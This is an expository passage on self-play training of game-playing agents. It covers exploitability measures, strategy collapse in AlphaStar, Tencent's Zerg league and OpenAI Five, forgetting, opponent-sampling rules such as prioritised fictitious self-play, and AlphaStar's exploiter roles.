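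All three steps make a missed weakness less likely. The last provides the best evidence, but it assumes that a method which finds weaknesses in small auctions will also find them in a large one, where they may be harder to reach. A smaller drawback of keeping the best of several results is that some will be high by luck, so the highest-scoring opponent should play a fresh set of games before anyone reports its score.

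The bound also makes trends hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against successive checkpoints of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The opponents' winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced checkpoints. Solly may have become less exploitable, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder to find. *Beyond Reasoning* says that an optimal opponent might win more.

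### The worst result against a held-out set

A test that takes fewer resources is to prepare opponents that the agent never meets in training and find its worst result against them. For AlphaStar, DeepMind trained 17 such opponents, each to follow a strategy that the researchers had picked from human play, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. The researchers then counted how many of these opponents the main agents beat in more than half of 160 games.

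Since the agent has not trained against these opponents, a good result is evidence that it can handle the strategies they represent. The agent's worst result is again a lower bound on what the best opponent could achieve against it. Counting the opponents beaten gives less information, because a narrow defeat and a total one count the same.

The set's usefulness also depends on how well its members play, because an agent that stops one opponent's version of a strategy may still lose to a better version. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found games among AlphaStar's published matches in which strong human players easily beat it with a cannon rush, even though DeepMind's set included that strategy.

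### Relative population performance

In a cyclic game, it can make more sense to compare whole populations than single agents. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed doing this by letting each population choose its best mixture of members. Vinyals and colleagues write the measure for two leagues A and B as

RPP(P_AB) = Nash(P_AB)ᵀ · P_AB · Nash(P_BA)

P_AB is the table of win rates, from 0 to 1, of league A's members against league B's. Nash(P_AB) and Nash(P_BA) are the probabilities with which A and B choose their members at equilibrium. The product of the table and these two sets of probabilities is A's expected score when both leagues choose this way, and a score of 50% means that they are even.

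Suppose league A contains a rock player, a paper player and a scissors player, while league B has only the first two. Counting a draw as half a win, A's scores are:

| | B's rock | B's paper |
|---|---|---|
| **A's rock** | 50% | 0% |
| **A's paper** | 100% | 50% |
| **A's scissors** | 0% | 100% |

The table averages 50%, so the leagues are equal by that measure. At equilibrium, however, A chooses paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which scores 67% against either member of B. B's best strategy is to choose rock one third of the time and paper two thirds. The relative population performance is 67%, and A has the advantage because it has a scissors player and B does not.

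*NeuPL* (2022), which trains a population within one network, states that some mixture of A's members is guaranteed to score at least this much against every mixture of B's. A stronger opponent outside B may do better against that mixture. Without its scissors player, A would be identical to B and score 50%. Both leagues would then always choose paper at equilibrium and lose every game to scissors.

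The guarantee also applies to the mixture and may not hold for any single member. A league of one rock, one paper and one scissors player can tie with any opponent on average by picking among the three at random, though each is maximally exploitable alone. The score also doesn't measure how well a league exploits weak opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues describe groups of agents that play rock-paper-scissors with different degrees of reliability. All the groups tie on this measure, but the more reliable ones win more against an opponent who always plays rock.

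If A has only one member, relative population performance is that agent's worst result against any member of B. In a symmetric game, if B contained every possible policy, the agent's exploitability, measured in win rate, would be 50% minus that result. The two measures differ mainly in how many of the possible policies B includes.

### "Nothing in the population beats it, so nothing does"

The inference from a population to the whole game has two premises:

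1. No member of the population beats the agent.
2. If any policy in the game beats the agent, some member of the population beats it too.

If both premises are true, no policy beats the agent. Researchers can check the first by playing enough games. The second is the one that fails, as it does for the paper player in league B, because that league has no scissors player to beat it. Self-play makes this kind of gap likely because the same training produces both the agent and its opponents.

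Including an exact best response in the population would repair the argument, because the second premise would then be true by definition. Including a trained opponent instead only replaces that premise with a weaker one, that if any policy beats the agent, this training will find one that does. The constant caller in poker and the chess agent show that training can fall well short of this.

In AlphaStar's StarCraft league, the exploiters, agents trained specifically to beat the main agents, did worse over time. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues saw a similar decline when they re-implemented the method, but suspected that the exploiters were getting worse at finding weaknesses, because free exploration rarely finds a winning plan against a strong agent. Both effects could be at work, and the exploiters' falling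 win rate cannot separate them. An upper bound on exploitability would show whether the main agents were becoming more robust, but *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* still lists a certified upper bound as an open problem even for its own large auction, a much simpler game than StarCraft.

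## Strategy collapse: how a population settles on a few strategies

In strategy collapse, a population narrows to a few strategies even though the game has others that beat them. OpenAI tried to prevent this when training OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) write that a collapsed agent "forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents" because it needs only "a narrow set of strategies to defeat its immediate past version".

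This definition concerns one agent that loses skills it once had. A population can also settle on a few strategies because none of its members ever learned the others well enough to win with them.

### Early attacks pay first

When self-play begins, both players defend badly. A rush needs only a few buildings and one or two kinds of unit, so even a clumsy rush can win. To win a long game, an agent has to survive the opening, build up an economy, and then produce and control a suitable army, and a mistake at any of these stages may lose the game. The agent therefore starts winning with rushes before it can make good use of a bigger economy.

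As a rough illustration, suppose a plan works only if the agent gets a certain number of decisions right, and it gets each one right half the time. It completes a plan with five such decisions in one game out of 32, and a plan with twenty in about one game out of a million. If reward comes only from completing a plan, the agent earns it more than 30,000 times as often with the short plan.

Berner and colleagues likewise write that in Dota 2, the longer the exact series of actions that leads to a reward, the less likely an agent is to explore it thoroughly. Han and colleagues give an example from StarCraft II. To produce Hydralisks, which are good against flying units called Mutalisks, a Zerg player first has to upgrade the main building to a Lair. People learn this from the game's instructions, but an agent makes the upgrade perhaps once among thousands of actions and needs a very large number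 of games to learn that it mattered.

AlphaStar and Tencent's agent both began by imitating people, so they did not have to discover long plans by chance alone. Imitation improves the odds of a long plan, but a long plan still has more places to go wrong than a rush does.

OpenAI's Dota 2 agents pursued a different kind of quick reward. In this game, two teams of five heroes fight over a map with three main paths, called lanes, and collect resources along them. At one stage of training, all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came their way. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources of the other two lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning each hero to certain lanes at random and penalising it for leaving them. The researchers later compared training with and without this rule and found little difference, so the agents might have abandoned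 the strategy anyway.

### A better plan loses at first

Once an agent has a strategy that works, most departures from it make its results worse. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of air units. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse if it builds air units instead, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It would have to keep losing with air units for a while to find out how good they are when used well, but after a loss, the training update makes it less likely to build them.

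Suppose the agent's usual attack wins 60% of its games, and it tries an air plan in one game out of 100. The air plan wins 20% at first and gains five percentage points with every 100 games of practice, so it needs 800 games to catch up. At a steady rate of one game in 100, this would take 80,000 games. But the air plan keeps losing, so the agent uses it less and less, say half as often after every 10,000 games. The number of air games it will ever play is then

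0.01 × 10,000 / ln 2 ≈ 144

With so little practice, the plan's win rate never gets above about 27%, however long training continues, and the agent stops using a plan that might have become its best.

Something similar happened in Dota 2 with Roshan, a powerful neutral creature that stays in one place. Early in training, the agents were too weak to fight it and learned to stay away. They still avoided it once they were strong enough to win, so they had no chance to discover that they could. OpenAI solved this by randomly lowering Roshan's health in training games, which sometimes made it very easy to kill.

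Researchers often encourage exploration with an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for choosing actions more randomly. Berner and colleagues tested several bonus sizes in early training. The agent explored too little when the bonus was smaller than their usual setting, and acted too randomly to win games when it was larger. A random change to one action can reveal a slightly better way to carry out the current plan, but it is much less likely to produce a new plan, which may need twenty unusual decisions in a row.

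### Other kinds of game disappear from the data

As more members of a population adopt the rush, more of their training games are short. If a rush lasts four minutes and a long game twenty, and half of the games are rushes, two thirds of recorded play comes after the fourth minute. If 99% of the games are rushes, that share falls below 4%. The agents get better at attacking and defending in the opening but get little practice at anything later. An agent that tries a long game will therefore play most of it badly. Its opponent is equally out of practice at long games but can rush instead, which it does well.

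The opponents also adapt, but only to the strategies they meet. At one point in its training, Tencent's main agent built Spore Crawlers, which defend against aircraft, whenever it saw that an opponent had walled off its base, even if it had not yet seen any aircraft or any building that produces them. Han and colleagues traced the habit to one strong opponent in the league, which walled off its base and then attacked from the air with Mutalisks. The response was sensible against that opponent, but the agent would have spent its resources on the wrong defence against a player who used the same wall to protect a ground attack.

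Adding more agents does not help much if they all start from the same policy. In AlphaStar's league, the exploiters (agents trained to find weaknesses in others) periodically went back to the policy that imitated human players, so they all restarted with the same strengths and gaps. If the imitation policy plays some strategy badly, every exploiter has to learn it separately, and each may abandon it for the same reason as the air plan. The league can then contain hundreds of players and still have none that plays that strategy well.

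### DeepMind's Protoss league, January 2019

Agents in the first AlphaStar league, which played only Protoss on a single map, eventually gave up their early Photon Cannon and Dark Templar rushes, which DeepMind calls "cheesy" and risky. Some later agents strengthened their economy by building more workers than a base would normally have. Others sacrificed two Oracles (flying units) to disrupt the enemy's workers.

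This league narrowed early and then recovered. DeepMind attributes the recovery to new counter-strategies, which the league was designed to produce. New agents kept branching off from existing ones with different tasks. One might have to beat a particular competitor, and another might have to beat a range of competitors while building more of a certain unit. Once some agents can stop a cannon rush, agents that rely on it lose to them, which pushes training toward other strategies. This explanation is plausible, but DeepMind's announcement describes only this league and doesn't compare it with one in which every agent had the same task.

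DeepMind picked agents for its test matches from the league's equilibrium mixture, without using the same one twice. The professional player MaNa was impressed to see different strategies in almost every game, but because he faced a different agent each time, that variety may not have existed within any single agent.

DeepMind's announcement reports no early Zerg rushes, and the league could not have produced any because no agent in it played Zerg. Han and colleagues later counted the units that AlphaStar's later Zerg agent built in recorded matches against people. Against other Zerg players, it built only Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens, all of which are available without a Lair. It built a few other kinds of unit against Terran and Protoss. The army was narrow, but unit counts can't show when the agent attacked, so they are not evidence of a rush.

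### Tencent's Zerg league, 2020

Han and colleagues at Tencent copied the structure of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent, two exploiters that trained against it, and two that looked for weaknesses in the whole league. All of them played Zerg. Training made the agents stronger, but they settled on early attacks, either a Zergling rush or a Roach push, and stayed with them. The league as a whole, not only its main agent, built few kinds of unit.

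The first version of their paper, from November 2020, describes how the agents' choice of units narrowed during a five-day run. They came to build mainly Zerglings, Roaches, Banelings, Queens and Ravagers, while the other Zerg units gradually disappeared. An earlier 20-day run with a different network produced much the same mixture, so training for longer did not restore the missing units. The main agent also received a description of a human player's opening and sometimes earned a reward for following it, but as training continued, it played much the same way whichever opening it received.

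Tencent had far less computing power than DeepMind:

| | AlphaStar | Tencent's system |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches played at once** | 192,000 | 6,720 |
| **New game data per second** | About 73 times Tencent's | – |
| **Data used in training per second** | About 30 times Tencent's | – |
| **Network parameters** | 139 million | 20 million |
| **Human games for imitation** | 971,000 | 309,571 |
| **Races and maps** | Three races, four maps | Zerg, one map |

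The two ratios differ because Tencent used each piece of game data about five times, while AlphaStar used it only twice. These figures are from the later version of the paper. For the hardware in the first version, Han and colleagues say AlphaStar used about 50 times as much data. They add that the comparison is not straightforward because AlphaStar had to divide its games among three races and four maps.

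Han and colleagues conjecture that the agents explored too little. In the first version of their paper, they also blamed the Zerg-against-Zerg matchup for offering fewer chances to discover new strategies. Their experiments varied the league's composition and the training method but not the amount of computing, so they can't show how much of the collapse was due to scale. Tencent's network was also much smaller than AlphaStar's, and its agents never faced Protoss or Terran opponents, against which a pure Roach army might have been less attractive.

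Tencent's account of its exploiters suggests one way that scale mattered. An AlphaStar exploiter assigned to a main agent trained for about a day before restarting. The same number of training steps would have taken Tencent more than ten days. Tencent's exploiters trained for fewer steps, so they could hardly catch up with the main agent, which never restarted, and the gap grew as training went on. They also restarted from a weaker policy. AlphaStar's imitation policy had reached the Diamond rank on Battle.net, while Tencent's lost about half its games against players at Platinum, one rank lower. The exploiters were therefore too weak to punish a predictable rush, as they were meant to.

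### When agreement is a fault

A population may also settle on one strategy because that strategy is the best. This is a fault only if the game contains another strategy that beats it. In the invented example with a rush, an economic opening and an early defence, the early defence beat the rush in 65% of games. A population that only rushes has collapsed, because a newcomer with an early defence would win most games against every member.

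If the example is changed only so that the rush beats the early defence in 55% of games, neither of the other plans beats the rush, which already beat the economic opening in 95%. A population that only rushes is then at equilibrium. It produces the same results in training as a rush-only population in the original example. In both, every member wins half of its games, and no game shows how the early defence would do. In the original example, however, equilibrium play uses the early defence in half of games, the rush in a third and the economic opening in a sixth, so a population needs all three plans to avoid being exploitable.

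To tell collapse from sound convergence, researchers therefore have to look for a winning strategy outside the population, for example by training a new opponent. Finding one proves that the population has collapsed, but a failed search proves little, because it may have missed a winning strategy that exists. A low estimate of exploitability is inconclusive for the same reason.

In the first version of their paper, Han and colleagues allowed that AlphaStar's Zerg army might be narrow because the best way to play Zerg against Zerg doesn't require diverse strategies. The later version omits this possibility and suggests only that exploring and staying diverse are difficult in these games. Unit counts alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

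There is better evidence of collapse in Tencent's own copy of AlphaStar's league. Tencent also trained a league whose exploiters started from a variety of human strategies, on the same hardware and also for one week. Its main agents did clearly better than the copy's, so stronger play was possible than the copy's agents had learned. However, part of the advantage may have come from playing similar strategies more skilfully.

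### Convergence in Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer. They share one memory, and a warrior can crash an opponent by writing a fatal instruction where the opponent will execute it. The last warrior running wins. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write and modify warriors. In each round, their algorithm evolved a new warrior to do as well as possible against the winners of all earlier rounds.

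To keep the search broad within a round, the algorithm sorted candidates by how many processes they started and how much of the memory they covered, and kept the best one of each type. A warrior with an unusual approach had to beat only similar warriors to survive, which gave it time to improve.

Warriors evolved in a single round, against one opponent, were specialists. Together, they defeated or matched 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but a typical one defeated only about 28%. With more rounds, the evolved warriors did better against the human-written ones, which they had not met during evolution, and warriors from independent runs became more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues conclude that there is pressure towards a single general-purpose behaviour, and compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

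This looks more like sound convergence than collapse. These warriors improved against 294 outsiders, whereas agents in a collapsed population improve only against one another. Some loss of variety is also expected when self-play works. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-play looks for the most robust solutions rather than all the ways to beat a given opponent.

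The agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it might seem, though, because the runs were not fully independent. In every run, the language model had the same prior knowledge and received the same manual for the programming language, including the same kind of example warrior. If it tends to write certain kinds of program, separate runs could converge for that reason. Evolution also slows down by design, because each winner joins a growing list of opponents and so changes the conditions for the next round less than the previous winner did. This would make warriors within a run more alike over time, but it doesn't explain why different runs should converge.

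A warrior that does well against many opponents may still be easy to beat. The single-round runs show that evolution can produce a specialist against one chosen opponent. A good test would be to evolve a new warrior against the final one alone. If the new warrior won easily, the final one would have a serious weakness despite its good results against human warriors.

### Agreement between partners

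In a cooperative game, the players share the reward, but an agent can still fail to coordinate with a partner it didn't train with. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, studied this with pairs of agents trained by self-play. In their simplest game, two agents earn a reward if they meet at the same one of four landmarks. All four are equally good, so a pair loses no reward by always meeting in the west. But if one of the two is then paired with an agent that always goes east, they will miss each other unless one adapts.

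The researchers trained five populations of four policies, each policy from a different random starting point. They then paired each policy with a copy of itself for 20 episodes. Thirteen of the 20 policies met their copies at the same landmark every time, and the other seven met at their favourite landmark in 65–85% of episodes. The favourites in each population covered an average of 2.8 of the four landmarks. Only one population covered all four, and in another, all four policies preferred the western landmark.

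Teiletche and colleagues call this mode collapse, but chance alone would produce nearly the same average. If four policies each pick one of four landmarks at random, the expected number of different landmarks is

4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.73

Across all 20 policies, seven preferred west, six south, four east and three north. This is also compatible with random choice, so the counts don't show that training leads separate runs to prefer the same landmark. The populations do still have gaps, and an agent trained with four partners who all go west will be poorly prepared for partners who go elsewhere.

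The same study found much stronger agreement in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks fetch onions, put them in a pot, start the pot, fetch a dish, scoop up the soup and serve it. The cooks earn a reward for each step. In another 20 self-play pairs, fetching onions made up 44% of the recorded steps on average and putting them in the pot 36%. Eleven of the pairs scooped up practically no soup, and serving rounded to 0% of the steps for all 20. These policies had different random starting points, so the shared habit must have come from the game, its rewards or the learning method. The pattern fits the mechanism seen in StarCraft, because the first steps earn a reward immediately, while serving depends on completing all the earlier ones.

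In Overcooked, this agreement was a problem even when the partners weren't strangers, because the aim is to serve as many soups as possible and these pairs served hardly any. It also affected the new agents that the researchers then trained, one to work with each population. The agents trained with self-play partners almost never put an onion in the pot, because their partners had always done it. When tested with partners who fetched dishes and served soup but never touched an onion, these agents scored zero in all five runs.

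Adding checkpoints from earlier in training increased each population from four partners to twelve, but agents trained with the larger populations also scored zero in the same tests. The older checkpoints were less skilled than the final policies but concentrated on the same tasks.

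## Forgetting, and the choice of past opponents

Older checkpoints did not help in Overcooked because they had the same gaps as the newer ones. In competitive games, they are the usual remedy for forgetting, which is a different problem.

### Forgetting and never having learned

An agent has forgotten something when it loses to a checkpoint it once beat. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, the paper agent beats the rock checkpoint, but the scissors agent that replaces it loses to rock every time.

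An agent that loses to a cannon rush may have forgotten how to stop it, or it may never have learned. To find out which, researchers can have the agent's earlier checkpoints play the same opponent. If any of them wins, the agent lost the skill during training. If they all lose, it probably never had it. The distinction matters because training can bring back old opponents to reteach a forgotten skill, but an agent that never faced a good cannon rush has no old opponent to learn from.

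Forgetting can happen because a neural network uses the same parameters in every situation. An update that improves play against current opponents may also change how the agent responds to earlier ones. If those earlier opponents no longer appear in training, training does not correct the change. Forgetting has a simpler cause in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that always plays the same move cannot beat both rock and paper. A StarCraft agent can scout its opponent and learn a different response to each plan, so it doesn't have to give up one response to learn another.

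### The latest copy, or a window of recent ones

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes training against only the latest copy as the oldest and simplest form of self-play. If that copy is live, it changes with every update, so the agent must keep adapting to it. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) avoids this by choosing a frozen checkpoint as the opponent at the start of each game. It picks the newest checkpoint with a fixed probability and otherwise picks uniformly at random among the older ones.

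Bansal and colleagues picked opponents from an adjustable window of checkpoints. When the newest checkpoint is number v, their program picks evenly among checkpoints δv to v, where δ is between 0 and 1. With 1,000 checkpoints, δ = 1 allows only the newest, δ = 0.5 allows roughly the newest 500, and δ = 0 allows all of them.

In 2017 Bansal and colleagues trained simulated sumo wrestlers with δ set to 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, then had the agents fight one another. Training against only the latest opponent (δ = 1) gave the worst results. The best setting for the ant-like body was δ = 0, which draws opponents from the whole training history. For the human-like body it was δ = 0.5, which draws them from the more recent half. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small arena, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. If so, an old checkpoint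 is useful only while the agent can still learn from playing it.

### Fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play trains each new policy against an even mixture of all earlier ones. It adapts fictitious play, a 1951 method for solving games.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors each new policy is the best response to an equal mix of all earlier ones, with a win scoring 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the first policy plays rock, the second plays paper. Against one rock player and one paper player, paper earns 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the third policy also plays paper. Against one rock player and two paper players, paper and scissors both earn 1/3. If the policy changes move whenever the old move and a new one are equally good, the next three policies play scissors, the three after that play rock, the next three play paper, and the cycle continues.

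The newest policy still cycles, and its counter still beats it every time, but the mixture of all the policies approaches one third of each move. A best response to a mixture of n policies earns exactly 1/n per game, which is about 0.003 when n is 300.

Vinyals and colleagues cite the general theorem: in two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. This depends on conditions that large training runs don't meet:

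- Each new policy must be a best response among all the strategies in the game, including those nobody has played yet. A neural network that gives up on air units after a few losses has not found a best response if air units were the right answer.
- The guarantee is for the mixture. To benefit from it, the player must pick one of the stored policies at random before each game. Someone who keeps only the final agent has no such guarantee.
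- The theorem describes what happens in the limit and doesn't say that a particular run has gone on long enough.

Uniform sampling also wastes games. If an agent has 500 checkpoints and nearly always beats 450 of them, nine games out of ten teach it very little. The waste matters less in small games such as Connect Four, where *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) used uniform sampling to train its test opponents.

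### OpenAI Five: 80% present, 20% past

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Berner and colleagues included the older versions to make the agent's strategies more robust and prevent collapse.

The program gave each past version i a quality score qᵢ and picked it with probability

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / (sum of e^(qⱼ) over all past versions j)

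Every ten iterations, it added the current agent to the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. When the current agent beat past version i, the program lowered that version's score:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N·pᵢ)

N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. When the past version won, its score stayed the same.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often the program picks each version. Suppose the current agent beats version i with probability wᵢ. In a game against a past version, the program picks version i with probability pᵢ, so the expected fall in its score is

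pᵢ · wᵢ · η / (N·pᵢ) = η·wᵢ / N

Because the pᵢ cancels out, the score of a version that the agent beats easily falls quickly even if that version rarely plays, while a difficult version keeps its score. Berner and colleagues observed that the agent stopped facing old versions while it was improving fast, and faced a wider range of them when progress slowed.

However, scores never go up. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version whose score is already low, that score stops falling, but the version becomes a common opponent again only when the other scores have come down towards it.

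### Prioritised fictitious self-play

AlphaStar's program instead chose past opponents according to the agent's current win rate against each. In prioritised fictitious self-play, agent A meets opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / (sum of f(P[A beats C]) over all candidates C)

The weighting function f turns a win rate x into a weight. Vinyals and colleagues used two:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^k

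f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The first, their default, gives the most weight to the opponents that beat the agent most often, and a larger k strengthens this preference. The second gives the most weight to evenly matched opponents. They used it when an agent was struggling, because an agent that loses every game learns little about what works.

Suppose an agent has 100 checkpoints. It beats 99 of them in 90% of games and loses every game to the last one. With k = 2, each of the 99 has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, which adds up to 0.99, while the last has a weight of 1. The last checkpoint therefore gets 1/1.99, or about 50%, of the games. Other rules give it very different shares:

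| Weighting | Share of games while the agent always loses | Share once the agent wins half |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 1% |
| (1 − x)^½ | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| 1 − x | 9.2% | 4.8% |
| (1 − x)² | 50.3% | 20.2% |
| x(1 − x) | 0% | 2.7% |

The share affects what the agent is rewarded for learning. Under uniform sampling, going from 0% to 50% against the last checkpoint raises the agent's average win rate by half a percentage point. If the change also lowers its win rate against each of the other 99 by more than about half a point, training will select against it. Under the squared weighting, the same improvement initially counts for as much as a gain of about 50 points against each of the others. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as moving from the best average result towards the best worst-case result. They add that an agent trained against a uniform mixture could ignore strong but rare counter-strategies.

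OpenAI's rule would also shift games toward the last checkpoint, but gradually. If all 100 scores start equal, the gap between the last checkpoint's score and the others grows by 0.9 × 0.01/100 = 0.00009 per game against a past version. The last checkpoint gets half of the games against past versions when the gap reaches ln 99, or about 4.6. If the program adds no new versions in the meantime, that takes roughly 51,000 games against past versions, or 255,000 games in total.

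Prioritised sampling can respond to forgetting at once only if its win rates are up to date. If the agent's recorded win rate against an opponent is 100%, both functions give that opponent a weight of zero. The agent would then never play it again, and training would not reveal that the agent had forgotten how to beat it. AlphaStar's program ran separate evaluation matches to keep its table of results current.

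AlphaStar's main agents, which were meant to play well against everyone, used several rules to choose opponents. They played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league, chosen by prioritised sampling. The other 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters trained against the main agents. If there were no such opponents, these games became self-play too. In the example, if the last checkpoint were the only player the agent had forgotten how to beat, it would be the opponent in about 25% of all games through prioritised sampling and in another 15% through the reserved share.

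Later systems often use milder versions. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, plays 80% of games against the current policy. For the rest, it chooses among checkpoints with weights of (1 − x)^½. The checkpoint that always wins would appear in only 0.6% of all games. *SkyNet* (2026), on the card game Skyjo, uses the current policy as the opponent 70% of the time and samples uniformly from past policies the other 30%.

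### AlphaStar's comparison of four rules

In 2019 Vinyals and colleagues compared four of these rules in the reduced version of AlphaStar's training, which had one map, only Protoss players and no exploiters. They used each agent's lowest win rate against its past versions, averaged over training, as an indicator of forgetting.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
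|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

The agents that trained only against the past kept their results against old versions but were much weaker overall. The mixture did well on both measures. It led self-play by only 21 Elo points, so almost all the evidence for including past opponents comes from the results against old versions.

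That measure is imperfect because an agent that had stopped changing would score about 50% against its past versions, so some of the gap between 46% and 71% may reflect steadier improvement rather than better memory. The researchers estimated each Elo rating from 11,000 games, which makes the ratings precise for these particular agents but doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs. They also found that prioritised sampling produced less exploitable agents than uniform sampling.

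### Big 2: when the latest copy does better

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about old checkpoints. In Big 2, four players each start with 13 cards and try to be the first to get rid of them. Patwa trained each agent on a laptop for 320,000 games against the current policy, a mixture of opponents that included up to 20 saved checkpoints, or a fixed program called Smart.

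He used two learning methods. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and Monte Carlo Q predicts the final score each action will lead to. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of each of three rule-based programs. A player as good as its opponents would win 25% of the time.

| Method and training opponents | Against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
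| PPO, current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, with checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, with checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Training against the current policy worked best in every comparison, even for beating Smart. Patwa argues that playing old checkpoints uses up part of a limited amount of training on mistakes the agent has already learned to punish. He thinks the variety of old checkpoints might make agents more robust in longer training.

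The differences are modest, and each result comes from a single training run. For PPO against Smart, the gap is 2.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 from 1,000 games per agent. All six comparisons between the current policy and checkpoints agree in direction, but they come from only two pairs of training runs.

The two groups also learned from different amounts of data. When the current policy played all four seats, the program recorded the decisions from all of them. When checkpoints took part, it recorded only the learner's seats, which could be as few as one of the four. This is a drawback of frozen opponents when games take a lot of compute to run. The lower scores may therefore come from having less data rather than from outdated opponents.

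The Big 2 study did not test forgetting, because its agents never played their own past versions after training. Its results are therefore compatible with AlphaStar's. In both, agents trained against the latest policy had average results close to those of agents trained against a mixture of opponents, but only the AlphaStar experiment tested whether the agents could still beat their predecessors. The convergence theorem doesn't apply to Big 2, which has four players, because it covers only two-player games.

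### Other evidence on past opponents

Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger benefit. They simulated three drones with nets chasing a fourth. One version of training used only the latest opponent. The other used the latest opponent half the time and chose the rest by prioritised sampling with (1 − x)². The percentages show how often the pursuers caught the evader in 10,000 attempts:

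| Pursuers | Evader trained against the latest opponent | Evader trained with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained against the latest opponent** | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| **Trained with the mixture** | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The pursuers trained with the mixture did better against both evaders. Gavin and Bronz report that agents trained against the latest opponent overfit less than agents trained against a fixed, rule-based one. They think the three-against-one setting probably helped, because it leaves the evader fewer ways to escape. As in Big 2, the test measures strength against other agents and doesn't show whether the weaker pursuers had forgotten anything.

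Small experiments may miss the effect. *Syllabus* (2024) compared self-play, uniform sampling and prioritised sampling in a game called LaserTag and found no difference between them. But training saved a copy of the agent only once every 800 updates, over 4,000 updates in total, so there were few past opponents to choose from. The test opponent also acted at random, and an agent can beat a random player even after forgetting a great deal.

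In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, training that favoured recent checkpoints levelled off after about three million steps. The researchers suspected overfitting to the newest opponents and continued training against a broader selection of older ones. The plateau fits that explanation but could also have other causes.

### Replay cannot supply a new strategy

Under all of these rules, the opponents come from policies that training has already produced. If no checkpoint has ever used a cannon rush, the agent will never face one, whatever the weighting function. The rules can prevent an agent from losing a skill, but they can't provide an opponent that would teach it a new one.

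A checkpoint also doesn't improve after it is saved. If the only cannon rushes in the population come from the first days of training, the agent will practise against clumsy ones. It may remember how to stop those and still lose to a player who rushes well.

A good record against past versions is therefore no evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. In the earlier league of one rock player and one paper player, the paper player has forgotten nothing, but it would lose every game to scissors. Paper is also the best response to any mix of these two opponents that is more than a third rock, so training the paper player against such a mix does not push it to change its strategy.

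## Exploiters: agents trained to find weaknesses

An exploiter can introduce strategies that are missing from the past checkpoints used in replay. If a population contains one rock player and one paper player, an agent trained only to beat the paper player will learn scissors, even though no checkpoint ever played it. Once the scissors player joins the population, the paper player starts losing and has to adapt. DeepMind built AlphaStar's league around this idea in 2019, and later researchers have mostly modified that design.

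### The three roles in AlphaStar's league

Twelve agents trained at the same time. Each of the three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All twelve started from the policy that imitated human players. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the roles differ mainly in which opponents an agent plays, when the training program saves a frozen copy of it, and how likely the program is to reset it to the imitation policy.

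| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Beat everyone | Beat the main agents | Beat the whole league |
| **Opponents** | 35% current main agents, 50% past players of all kinds, 15% past players it struggles against | Current main agents, with some games against their past versions while it wins less than 20% | Past players of all kinds, with difficult ones more often |
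| **Copy saved** | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| **Reset** | Never | After every save | After a quarter of saves |

A step is one decision by the agent. Each AlphaStar agent trained at about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. A league exploiter that always reached its time limit would go almost two days between resets, on average.

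A main exploiter that has just been reset to the imitation policy may lose nearly every game to the current main agent, which gives it little to learn from. The program therefore lets it practise against older versions of the main agents, preferring those it can beat about half the time. A league exploiter instead looks for a strategy that no player in the league can beat, including earlier exploiters.

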